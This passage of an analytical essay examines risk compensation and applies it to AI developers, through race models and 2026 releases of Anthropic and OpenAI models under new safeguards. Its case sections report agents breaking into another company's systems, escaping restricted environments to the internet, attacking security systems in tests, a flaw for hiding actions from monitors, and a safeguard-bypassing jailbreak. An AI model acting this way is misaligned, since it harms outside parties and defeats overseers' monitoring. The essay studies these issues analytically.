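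Alexeev (2026) challenges the study in the most detail in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*. He argues that Doleac and Mukherjee used some wrong dates for the laws, invalid statistical tests and Google data whose origin nobody can verify. After correcting for these problems, he found no increase in opioid-related emergency admissions. *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, an article in Filter, a magazine that favours harm reduction, adds that hospital figures were missing for some quarters in 15 states and did not match the original study's in another 10. If these objections are correct, they remove most of the evidence for riskier drug use. But Alexeev's new estimate is for hospital admissions, so it doesn't establish what happened to deaths.

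Studies of deaths disagree:

- Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, linked the laws to 9 to 11 per cent fewer opioid-related deaths, and found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. Doleac and Mukherjee think their own estimates are more precise because they used monthly local data, more controls and an extra year.
- *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* found more deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids after states passed naloxone laws. It suggests that drug policies had pushed users towards illegal drugs. States may also have passed the laws because such deaths were already rising.
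- *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* supports wider access through pharmacies and says its findings are consistent with earlier research against moral hazard.

An offset also requires an expected benefit, and the original claim is weakest on this point. A law saves lives only if it puts naloxone near people who overdose. Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, objected in CNBC's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018) that the study treated a new law as if it gave everyone easy access at once. The change in Baltimore itself was large, from 42 kits a month to 769, according to Doleac and Mukherjee. But the experts interviewed for *Expert views on state-level naloxone access laws* expected laws that work through pharmacies to reduce deaths only modestly, because of cost and stigma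 and because community programmes reach more of the people at highest risk. If a law should have cut deaths by only 2 per cent, a finding of no change could mean either a full offset or no offset.

Alexeev's result raises the same problem for the critics. If the laws had led to many more rescues, hospital admissions should have risen at least a little, because rescued people usually go to hospital. Alexeev found no change, which may mean that the early laws did little to increase naloxone use. In that case, neither side has learned much about how people behave when they have naloxone in the house.

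Naloxone is therefore a poor example of a proven large offset. The same dispute is likely to recur over other services for drug users, because researchers often can't randomise access to them. *Do Drug Consumption Rooms Reduce Drug-Related Hospitalizations?* (2026) describes similar concerns about supervised drug consumption rooms, and explains that researchers cannot withhold access for a study.

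### Has the idea delayed useful measures?

Mantzari and colleagues think the idea of risk compensation has done more harm than compensation itself. They argue that people use the idea to oppose measures they already dislike, and that it slows the adoption of measures that work. They quote another researcher who called the theory a "dead horse", and add that it now needs burying.

Examples of people using the argument in this way are easy to find. In 2020 a reader's letter to the BMJ, *Re: Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis*, warned that masks might be self-defeating if people neglected distance and handwashing. *Can Safety Regulations Make Us Less Safe?* (2017), from FEE, a group that campaigns for free markets, suggests that compulsory helmets with full face masks may have increased neck and brain injuries in sport. Slate's *The insidious idea about “safety” that keeps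 putting us in danger* compares such claims with the argument that welfare traps people in poverty, and says they appeal to anyone who prefers the status quo.

These examples show that people use the argument, but not how much delay it has caused. The sceptics' best example is the World Health Organization's early caution about masks, but concern about a false sense of security was only part of the reason for that caution.

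Waiting can do a lot of harm even if some compensation is likely. Suppose a measure would prevent 100 deaths a month if nobody changed their behaviour. If compensation offsets 25 per cent of that benefit, the measure prevents 75 deaths a month, but if it offsets 150 per cent, the measure causes 50 extra deaths. If those are the only two possibilities, introducing the measure at once saves lives on average as long as the chance of the second outcome is below 60 per cent. The case for acting is stronger if the government can measure the results and withdraw a harmful measure, and weaker if people would keep their riskier habits after it was withdrawn.

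Economists who defend the theory mostly don't claim that offsets are always large. Doleac and Mukherjee say Peltzman argued that changes in behaviour would reduce the benefit of safer cars "at least somewhat", and they accept that the effect for seat belts was small compared with the lives saved. They also cite a 2004 study by Cohen and Dehejia, who found that car insurance causes a large increase in road deaths. Insurance reduces what drivers pay for a crash without making the crash less deadly, so a change in behaviour that only slightly reduces the benefit of seat belts could do serious harm when insurance causes it.

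Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Mantzari and colleagues begin with risk homeostasis, and the evidence they collect is a good reason to reject it as a general rule. That evidence doesn't refute ordinary risk compensation, and they allow that some people may compensate enough to reduce a measure's benefit. One of the researchers behind the go-kart experiment takes a similar position in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, an article for safety professionals. He is convinced that people compensate, but points out that American football players, who take more risks in their protective gear, still have far fewer injuries than they would without it.

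## Models of AI developers who respond to safer technology

In Trammell's model, a developer without rivals decides how powerful a system to release. Competition gives a developer another reason to accept danger, because a more capable system can win customers or a lasting lead that would otherwise go to a rival. Several economists and political scientists have included competition in their models. These models show what would happen if developers followed certain incentives, but they don't measure how developers actually behave.

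A small invented race shows what competition adds. The prize is the same size whoever wins it, and each firm chooses how capable a system to build:

chance of winning = own performance / everyone's performance

chance that the winner's system causes no disaster = exp(−performance/S)

S is the amount of safety work, as in Trammell's model. A firm gets nothing if it loses, and it counts a disaster as no worse than losing. A single firm would win the prize with any system, so it would build the safest one. With two equal firms, extra performance raises a firm's chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/(2 × performance) and lowers its chance of avoiding disaster at a proportional rate of 1/S. The two rates are equal when performance is S/2, so both firms choose that level, and the risk of disaster is 39 per cent. With three firms the risk is 49 per cent. The prize is fixed, so all of this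 risk comes from competition for it.

### The safety-performance tradeoff

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety always lead to safer AI systems. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, poses the question as a puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act on human values, and they tell every company. A few years later, the systems in use are as risky as before. The model explains this in four steps:

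1. For each level of safety, there is a highest performance that a firm can reach. A firm that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if nothing goes wrong, much as an investor accepts risk for a higher return.
2. The breakthrough makes every level of performance safer.
3. More performance now costs less in risk, and each firm wants it in order to beat its rivals.
4. The extra performance uses up some or all of the safety gain.

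The invented race has the same parts. Suppose that no firm can push performance above 3:

| Safety work (S) | Performance each firm chooses | Risk if performance had stayed at 1 | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 4 | 2 | 22% | 39% |
| 6 | 3 | 15% | 39% |
| 12 | 3 | 8% | 22% |
| 24 | 3 | 4% | 12% |

Safety work triples over the first three rows, but the risk does not fall. After that, the limit works like the ceiling in Trammell's model, and further safety work reduces the risk. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary. In its graph, too, small safety advances don't reduce the risk until firms reach that boundary.

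Oddly, this implies that safety research helps most when companies don't care about safety, because careless companies are already at the boundary. Where companies still show restraint, a small advance may only encourage them to take more risk. Modeling Cooperation adds that the model leaves out the possibility that safety work might also move the boundary outwards. Companies at the boundary would then compensate somewhat, though probably less than companies far from it.

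A safety breakthrough can raise total risk in the model, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls these assumptions quite restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice.

The result in the invented race depends heavily on the formula for winning. Suppose the odds depend on the difference between the firms' performance instead of the ratio, so that each extra unit multiplies a firm's odds by about 2.7. Both firms then choose the safest possible system as long as S is below 2. When S rises just above 2, both switch to the maximum performance of 3, and the risk rises from zero to about 78 per cent. The same small improvement had no effect under the first formula. Neither formula comes from data on AI companies, so a full offset or a backfire in a model like this is a possibility to check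 for rather than a forecast.

### States that deploy before they know how to do it safely

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models two states racing to deploy a technology such as an AI weapon. Each state advances by chance through three levels of knowledge. At the first two levels, it can wait or deploy the strongest version it knows how to build. At the second, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third, it has mastered the technology and can use it without danger. A disaster reduces each state's utility by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's utility by a smaller amount, which the researchers call enmity.

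In one of their examples enmity is 0.3, and one state starts a level ahead. Their settings imply these results:

| Chance of disaster each time a state deploys its strongest version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and deploy a weaker version only if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the other waits, but both deploy their strongest if they draw level | 9% |
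| 16% | Both always deploy their strongest version | 17% |
| 6% | Both always deploy their strongest version | 6% |

Reducing the danger of the strongest version from 22 to 16 per cent more than quadruples the overall risk, because both states stop waiting. Even a reduction to 6 per cent leaves the overall risk higher than it was at the start. These are the best cases, since the researchers assume the states settle on the least dangerous stable pattern of behaviour.

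Stafford and colleagues prove that this can happen when the states are level, for certain ranges of the model's settings, and use numerical calculations for cases where one state is ahead. The result still holds when they add more states, or when a disaster harms only the state that caused it. The main condition is that rivals are not already deploying the riskiest technologies. In that case, according to the summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, risk compensation weakens or reverses safety improvements.

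More enmity never lowers the risk, but it makes safety improvements more likely to help. Bitter rivals would deploy their strongest weapons anyway, so making those weapons safer reduces the danger. This is the same effect as at the performance boundary, except that the actors are hostile states rather than careless companies.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety results until the results are good enough to reduce the danger substantially. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers had avoided using for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments to deploy them. But to follow this advice, researchers need to know that a government is holding back. If it is going to deploy the weapons anyway, withholding the research makes everyone less safe.

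They also find that a state slightly behind can be more dangerous than one that is level, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this, as its title indicates. That finding concerns a player's position in the race, not how people respond to safer technology.

### When cheaper computing makes AI safer

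Developers may also become safer or more dangerous when their inputs get cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Safety is measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster:

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety = A × (computing for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

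A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how well extra computing produces safety and performance, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper chips lead a firm to use four times as much computing for each purpose. The extra safety computing doubles the odds of avoiding disaster, but performance also doubles, which divides those odds by 2^θ. If the chance of avoiding disaster was 90 per cent (odds of 9 to 1), it rises to about 93 per cent when θ is 0.5, stays the same when θ is 1, and falls to about 86 per cent when θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues conclude that, in general, cheaper computing lowers safety among identical firms only if θ is greater than α/β.

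They found the firms' best choices by computer because the equations have no simple solution. The rule also depends on the power laws above. There is good evidence that AI performance grows with computing power in this way but, as they acknowledge, far less evidence that safety does. θ could also be low or even negative in some markets. Few people would buy a fast self-driving car that crashes, so a car company can't gain much by giving up safety for performance.

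In the same model, a large enough subsidy to one firm can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because the subsidised firm gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even when it goes to the somewhat more cautious firm.

### Harm to people outside the company

Safety work can lead to a dangerous release even without a race between developers. A company won't release a system if it expects the system to ruin the business or kill its own staff. A household robot that occasionally kills a baby, for example, wouldn't be profitable. Safety work can reduce the danger to a level the company accepts but that is still far above what everyone else would accept.

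Suppose a company gains 1 if a release goes well and loses 9 if it ends in catastrophe. It will release the system if the risk is below 10 per cent. Society as a whole, including the company, gains 10 or loses 9,990, so the release is worthwhile for society only if the risk is below 0.1 per cent:

- At a risk of 30 per cent, the company keeps the system back and nobody is harmed.
- Safety work reduces the risk to 8 per cent. The company releases the system and expects to gain 0.2, but society expects to lose 790.
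- More safety work reduces the risk to 0.05 per cent, and the release is good for everyone.

In the middle case, the safety work is harmful only because the company would not have released the system without it. If the company would have released the system at 30 per cent anyway, the same work removes nearly three quarters of the risk. The argument is also strongest when the remaining danger is hard to see. For example, researchers might fix the everyday failures that make weak systems unprofitable but leave a rare failure that appears only in powerful ones. If failures instead get gradually milder as safety work improves, companies get more warning, and partial progress is more valuable.

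Harm to outsiders is the main difference between this case and that of a driver with a new seat belt, who bears most of the danger of driving faster himself. In the example above, the company's gain is almost no evidence of whether the release was a good idea.

Making companies bear more of the harm from a disaster would lower the risk, but it might not stop them responding to safer technology. In the invented race between two firms, the risk is 39 per cent if a firm counts a disaster as no worse than losing. It falls to 22 per cent if each firm also loses an amount equal to the prize in a disaster, and to 5 per cent if that extra loss is nine times the prize. In all three cases, doubling the safety work still leads firms to double their performance, which leaves the risk unchanged, because the offset depends only on the model's formulas and not on how much of the harm firms bear.

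*technical ai safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar worry for a different reason ("p doom" means the probability of an AI catastrophe). It argues that if research shows that AI needs more safeguards and no law requires them, cautious companies will adopt them and slow down, letting reckless companies take the lead. This isn't risk compensation, because nobody takes more risk in response to being safer. The argument also assumes that safety measures slow companies down, whereas the breakthrough in Modeling Cooperation's puzzle reduces performance only slightly.

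### What the 2026 models add

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing AI development to let safety research catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms would slow down voluntarily. In their model, safety advances at a fixed speed, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

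Faster safety progress makes restraint more likely in this model, which is the opposite of risk compensation. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year at top speed, and getting ahead of safety brings a constant yearly risk. Keeping pace with safety is then better for both than racing if the risk is above:

10 per cent × (1 − g)

If safety advances at half of top speed, restraint is worthwhile when the yearly risk is at least 5 per cent. At four fifths of top speed, the threshold falls to 2 per cent, because firms give up less by waiting when safety advances quickly. A firm may still be tempted to race alone, so lasting restraint needs stricter conditions. Firms that keep pace with safety use every safety advance to increase capability, but they run no risk in doing so.

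This is compatible with the safety-performance model. A single breakthrough makes extra performance less dangerous now, while steady progress makes waiting more attractive, and both effects could apply to the same company. Fudenberg and Koh also find that if the risk is low enough, racing remains stable even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. They model firms that care only about lost profits, and note that firms that cared about wider losses would find restraint easier.

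Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a paper dated November 2026, gives the nearest thing to an offset fraction for AI. Three companies choose what share of their computing to spend on making AI more capable, during a period when AI increasingly does the research itself. They share the danger, but the first to finish is more likely to win a commercial prize. Gan then makes safety research more productive and works out how the companies respond:

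| Productivity of safety research | Share spent on capability | Risk of catastrophe if the share had stayed at 50% | Risk with the response | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 50% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 61% | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 78% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| 2 times | 95% | 32% | 44% | 29% |

Companies speed up because, with better safety research, a month's delay removes less danger. The offset is smaller in the last row because companies can spend at most 95 per cent, which acts as a performance boundary.

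More productive safety research can also make companies more careful. If safety research is only three quarters as productive as at the starting level, companies also spend 95 per cent on capability, because a month's delay adds too little protection to be worthwhile. Raising productivity to the starting level then makes them slow down. Better safety research can therefore make companies bolder or more careful, depending on how productive it already is.

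These percentages are not estimates for real companies. The 75 per cent risk is a forecasting group's judgement, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that companies would spend 50 per cent at the start. The model also fixes the share of computing that goes to safety and leaves out losses outside the companies. The offset of about 30 per cent follows from these assumptions, and its resemblance to some of the seat belt results is not evidence that it is correct.

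Two models of more ordinary harms reach different conclusions about regulation. In both, AI companies sell to other businesses, which adapt a general AI model for particular uses. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak safety rules can reduce safety if they apply only to the adapting businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that minimum standards raise spending on safety, and that competition between the adapting businesses generally makes them spend more than would maximise the industry's profits. Tsoy attributes the earlier paper's result partly to its simplified cost formula. But his own model leaves out catastrophes and assumes that more safety never makes a product less useful, which removes the tradeoff behind most of the worrying results above.

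Other recent models can't be used to test for risk compensation because they hold developers' behavior fixed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) varies how productive safety research is but keeps the path of capabilities the same. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies one company that follows a regulator's rule, with its rival outside the model.

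The second paper is still useful for choosing rules. If a regulator fixes how much computing a company may use for capability, better safety research reduces the danger without changing the schedule. If the regulator instead caps monthly risk, at 1 per cent for example, it sets the target level of risk that people set for themselves in Wilde's theory. A company at that cap can use better safety research to go faster, and its monthly risk stays at 1 per cent.

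## What AI developers and users did when safeguards improved

Many AI companies have set themselves limits somewhat like a regulator's cap on monthly risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document explaining how the company plans to manage danger as its models become more capable. OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks describe dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or attack well-protected computers, and the safeguards that models with those abilities need.

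Under a condition like this, better safeguards allow a company to release a more dangerous model. Several companies did so in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards and released the models.

### When a release condition leads to compensation

Suppose a company sells an old model that has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. It has also built a stronger one, which would have a 10 per cent chance, and has kept it back. Its engineers then develop safeguards that remove 95 per cent of the danger from either model:

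| What the company sells | Yearly risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| Old model, no new safeguards | 0.2% |
| Old model with the safeguards | 0.01% |
| Stronger model with the safeguards | 0.5% |
| Stronger model, no new safeguards | 10% |

If the company's limit is 1 per cent, it can now release the stronger model, as its rule intends. But the risk has risen from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent, when the safeguards alone would have reduced it to 0.01 per cent, so the offset is about 258 per cent. A release can therefore follow the company's rule and still be a case of risk compensation.

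If the company would have released the stronger model even without the safeguards, they reduce the risk from 10 to 0.5 per cent, with no offset. If it would have withheld the model, the release is worthwhile only if the model's benefits justify the extra 0.3 percentage points of risk, much of which falls on people who are not its customers.

The rule fails if the company overestimates its safeguards, raises the limit to suit a product it wants to sell, or overlooks dangers the safeguards don't cover.

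### Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. It said it hoped to offer models this capable to all its users once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. In June it declared the safeguards "robust enough" and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

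The main new safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. They pass those requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Approved partners got the stronger underlying model under another name, Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic had therefore replaced one precaution, a short list of users, with another, classifiers, much as some men replaced condoms with PrEP. If classifiers remove 99.9 per cent of the danger from each user, a thousandfold increase in users cancels the benefit. A smaller increase would cancel it if, as seems likely, people who want to misuse the model are more common among the public than among vetted defenders.

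Anthropic's tests suggest strong protection but can't measure that percentage. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that enables a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

The company said it made the classifiers deliberately cautious so that it could release the model both safely and quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company accepted more false alarms, in which the classifiers block harmless requests, to make the model's other abilities widely available. This is good evidence that the safeguards led to wider deployment. It isn't evidence of carelessness, because the company was trying to release the useful abilities without the dangerous ones.

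The classifiers do not cover some dangers. More than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involve no switch to the weaker model, and in those sessions users get essentially the full abilities of Mythos 5. In Anthropic's automated tests, misaligned behaviour such as deception was rare and about as common as in Opus 4.8. But Fable 5 can work on its own for longer than earlier Claude models. If it misbehaves equally often and each failure does more damage, the total harm rises. The classifiers would not prevent this harm, just as PrEP does not prevent syphilis.

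Three days after the launch, the American government applied export controls to both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic says many weaker models could find the same flaws. It then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Once again a new safeguard preceded a wider release, but this time the government was mainly responsible for holding the model back.

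### OpenAI's pauses and the release of Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

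A second reason for caution was Astra, a model then in development. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

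OpenAI isolated its training systems more strictly and expanded its monitoring of what models do and how they reason. On 28 August it restarted the large training run. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was at the critical level and announced that the safeguards were good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that more people would get access once the company was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

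OpenAI's pace depended on how safe it thought its systems were, much as Henderson slowed down while his daughter's seat belt was off. This doesn't show how much of the safeguards' benefit was offset, because a company that resumes its old pace may still be safer than before.

In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent, a reduction of 79 per cent. This improvement would disappear if people made about 4.8 times as many forbidden requests (41/8.5), or if each successful request did about 4.8 times as much harm.

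Persistent attackers would weaken the protection. If someone can try ten times and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent with Sol and 59 per cent with Astra. That is a reduction of only about 41 per cent, which a 1.7-fold increase in harm would cancel. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including stricter rules for accounts it considers risky. The calculation mainly shows that we can't tell how much safer a release is from its refusal rate alone.

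Astra itself may also have been safer. OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model that behaves well in a simulation may not do so elsewhere.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and some escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. It fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

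OpenAI announced the resumption on 23 October. A day earlier, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had said that a pilot review earlier in the year found several other weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. A company that overestimates the monitoring it relies on will take more risk than it intended, like the overconfident developer in Trammell's model.

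OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. Fortune reported that the release was a few weeks late. The delay suggests that the release condition was more than a formality. If companies announced safeguards and then released every model on schedule, it would be hard to tell whether the safeguards had influenced release decisions.

### Competition can loosen the same commitments

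Companies also change how much risk they accept for reasons unrelated to better safeguards. In the first version of its framework, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version that took effect in February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations if other companies don't.

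Anthropic's reason for the change was that the total danger depends on several developers. If a careful company stops and others continue, those with the weakest protections determine the pace of development. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. This argument doesn't depend on models having become safer, so the change was not risk compensation. But the change makes the Fable 5 release, which came less than four months later, harder to interpret. The company gave the safeguards as its reason for the timing, but the looser policy could also have made it more willing to release the model. The July 2026 version of the policy still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

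Other companies have similar provisions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Some let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. OpenAI also says in its framework that it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

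The argument for these provisions is that strict safeguards at one company achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help from another. Williams and colleagues object that companies know too little about each other's safeguards to judge whether people can. The argument is also stronger for weapons than for bad health advice. Someone who wants to build a weapon may need only one model with weak safeguards, but the harm from bad health advice grows with the number of people who receive it, so a second company with weak safeguards adds to the harm.

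Small changes can also accumulate. If two companies take turns accepting 5 per cent more risk than the other, the risk is 63 per cent higher after ten turns. This is almost the reverse of risk compensation, because one company becomes less careful when another is less safe. The same provisions could make safety improvements more valuable, because a company whose rival adopts strong safeguards can no longer justify weakening its own by pointing to that rival.

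### Whether developers were holding back

Trammell suggests that training on human feedback encouraged some companies to release more powerful models. This is hard to check because the same training also makes models more useful, so a company may release a chatbot because it is a better product rather than because it is less dangerous. The Mythos release is a clearer case, because Anthropic first said it was holding the model back for safety reasons, then released a model of that class when it thought the safeguards were ready.

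In 2026, Anthropic kept a powerful model from the public for more than two months, and OpenAI interrupted training twice and delayed the release of Astra. At least for these two leading companies, these events count against the main reply to Trammell, which was that developers were hardly holding back and might never do so, in which case safety work keeps its full benefit.

The companies may have shown restraint for reasons other than fear of a catastrophe. A break-in at another company can lead to lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. But if better safeguards reduce these consequences, companies can still compensate by taking more risks, just as they can when the danger of a catastrophe falls.

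The restraint may not have been large. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted about 25 days in total, and the company stressed in a newsletter that the first was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". In Trammell's model, safety work can backfire only if danger keeps an activity far below the level it would otherwise reach, and a delay of a few weeks is little evidence of that.

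OpenAI and Anthropic offered advanced cyber abilities only to small groups, although many more customers would presumably have used them. Better safeguards might bring an ordinary release forward by only a few weeks, but greatly increase the number of people who can use a model for hacking. If so, wider access would offset more of the safeguards' benefit for cyberattacks than for most other harms.

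Some safety work also slows companies down. OpenAI held Astra back because its own tests had shown how capable the model was. It also estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the models being monitored. With a fixed amount of computing, OpenAI could therefore run those models about 17 per cent less (1 − 1/1.2). Wearing a seat belt takes almost no time or effort, so it has no comparable effect on how much people drive.

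### Whether users give AI agents more freedom

A person who uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can approve each step or let it run unsupervised. Better safeguards might encourage people to supervise less. All four of Hedlund's conditions could apply: users may notice the safeguards, they may feel safer because of them, checking every step is tedious, and often nobody makes users do it.

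The launch documents for Fable 5 and Astra don't show whether users gave their agents more freedom after the new protections were added. Anthropic reports how often its classifiers step in, and OpenAI reports how Astra behaves in tests, but neither gives before-and-after figures for how much freedom users allowed. Some of the protections could make people more attentive. For example, if OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before the agent can continue.

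A before-and-after comparison would probably exaggerate how much users respond to a better safeguard, because people also give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Suppose 20 per cent of new users let their agents work without approval, and this rises to 30 per cent after three months with no change in safeguards. Among similar users who get a new monitor during those months, it rises from 20 to 35 per cent. Comparing the second group before and after would suggest that the monitor caused the whole 15-point rise, although it caused only five points of it.

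A company could avoid this problem by giving the monitor to randomly chosen users first. It would have to tell those users about the monitor, since a protection can't make people feel safer if they don't know it exists. It would also have to keep the agent the same. New protections often arrive with a more capable model, and people might supervise that model less simply because it makes fewer mistakes.

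Even a small change in supervision could matter if the monitor covers only some dangers. Suppose an agent would take ten unauthorised actions and make 40 ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file. A user who checks its work catches half of each, which leaves 25 harmful events. A monitor that stops 90 per cent of the unauthorised actions but no mistakes would reduce this to 20.5 if the user kept checking. If the user stopped checking, one unauthorised action and all 40 mistakes would get through, for a total of 41.

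### How well the seat belt comparison works

Writers on AI often borrow from car safety. The title of *Unsafe at any AUC* refers to Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which argued against blaming crashes simply on reckless drivers. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model performs.) The paper similarly argues that AI safety depends on companies, incentives and working habits as well as on the technology. Nader's argument helps decide who is responsible for safety, but it isn't evidence of how strongly people respond to protection.

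The seat belt studies are a poor guide to how much riskier behavior offsets the benefit of AI safeguards. Drivers usually had no part in designing their belts, but an AI company designs its safeguards, judges whether they are good enough and decides what to release, while other people bear much of the danger. If the company makes release conditional on adequate safeguards, those safeguards also permit the riskier activity, whereas drivers don't have to prove that their belts work before driving faster.

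Anti-lock brakes in taxis are a closer comparison. They help to prevent accidents, as AI classifiers are meant to, and taxi drivers have a commercial reason to go faster. The Munich trial found no clear safety benefit from the brakes. But a company that releases a few models a year, under scrutiny from governments and outside testers, is very different from a taxi driver. The comparison is a reason not to assume that AI offsets will be as modest as most of those for seat belts, but we can't get a better figure from it.

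*Unsafe at any AUC* also describes an aviation case that may be more relevant than either. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 aircraft and told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety. That evidence did not apply to the 737 because the two aircraft differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. AI companies could make the same mistake by releasing a model because its safeguards worked in a laboratory.

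### What an estimate for AI would need

No estimate of an AI offset fraction from observed behaviour appears to exist. The figure of about 30 per cent from Gan's race model depends on assumptions about how companies behave. To estimate it from real releases, researchers would need to know:

- how much harm the model would have caused if the company had released it without the new safeguards
- how much the safeguards reduce that harm when the model and its users stay the same
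- what the company would have released, when and to whom, if the safeguards had not existed
- how much harm followed, including kinds that the safeguards don't cover

The hardest question to answer is whether better safeguards change which models companies release and when. Companies release few models, each different from the last, and rivals, governments and new discoveries also affect the timing. Researchers can't randomly assign better safeguards to some companies. A company could help by recording in advance which models it would release without a planned safeguard, and on what date. The record might be self-serving, but it would be more informative than an explanation written after the release.

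The harm is also difficult to count. Disasters are too rare, so researchers would probably have to use smaller incidents, such as unauthorised actions per million tasks. These counts are subject to detection bias, because better monitoring could raise the number of known incidents even while agents are becoming safer. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but it has also been looking much harder since July. Researchers would need to search old and new activity records with the same methods to tell whether the true number had changed.
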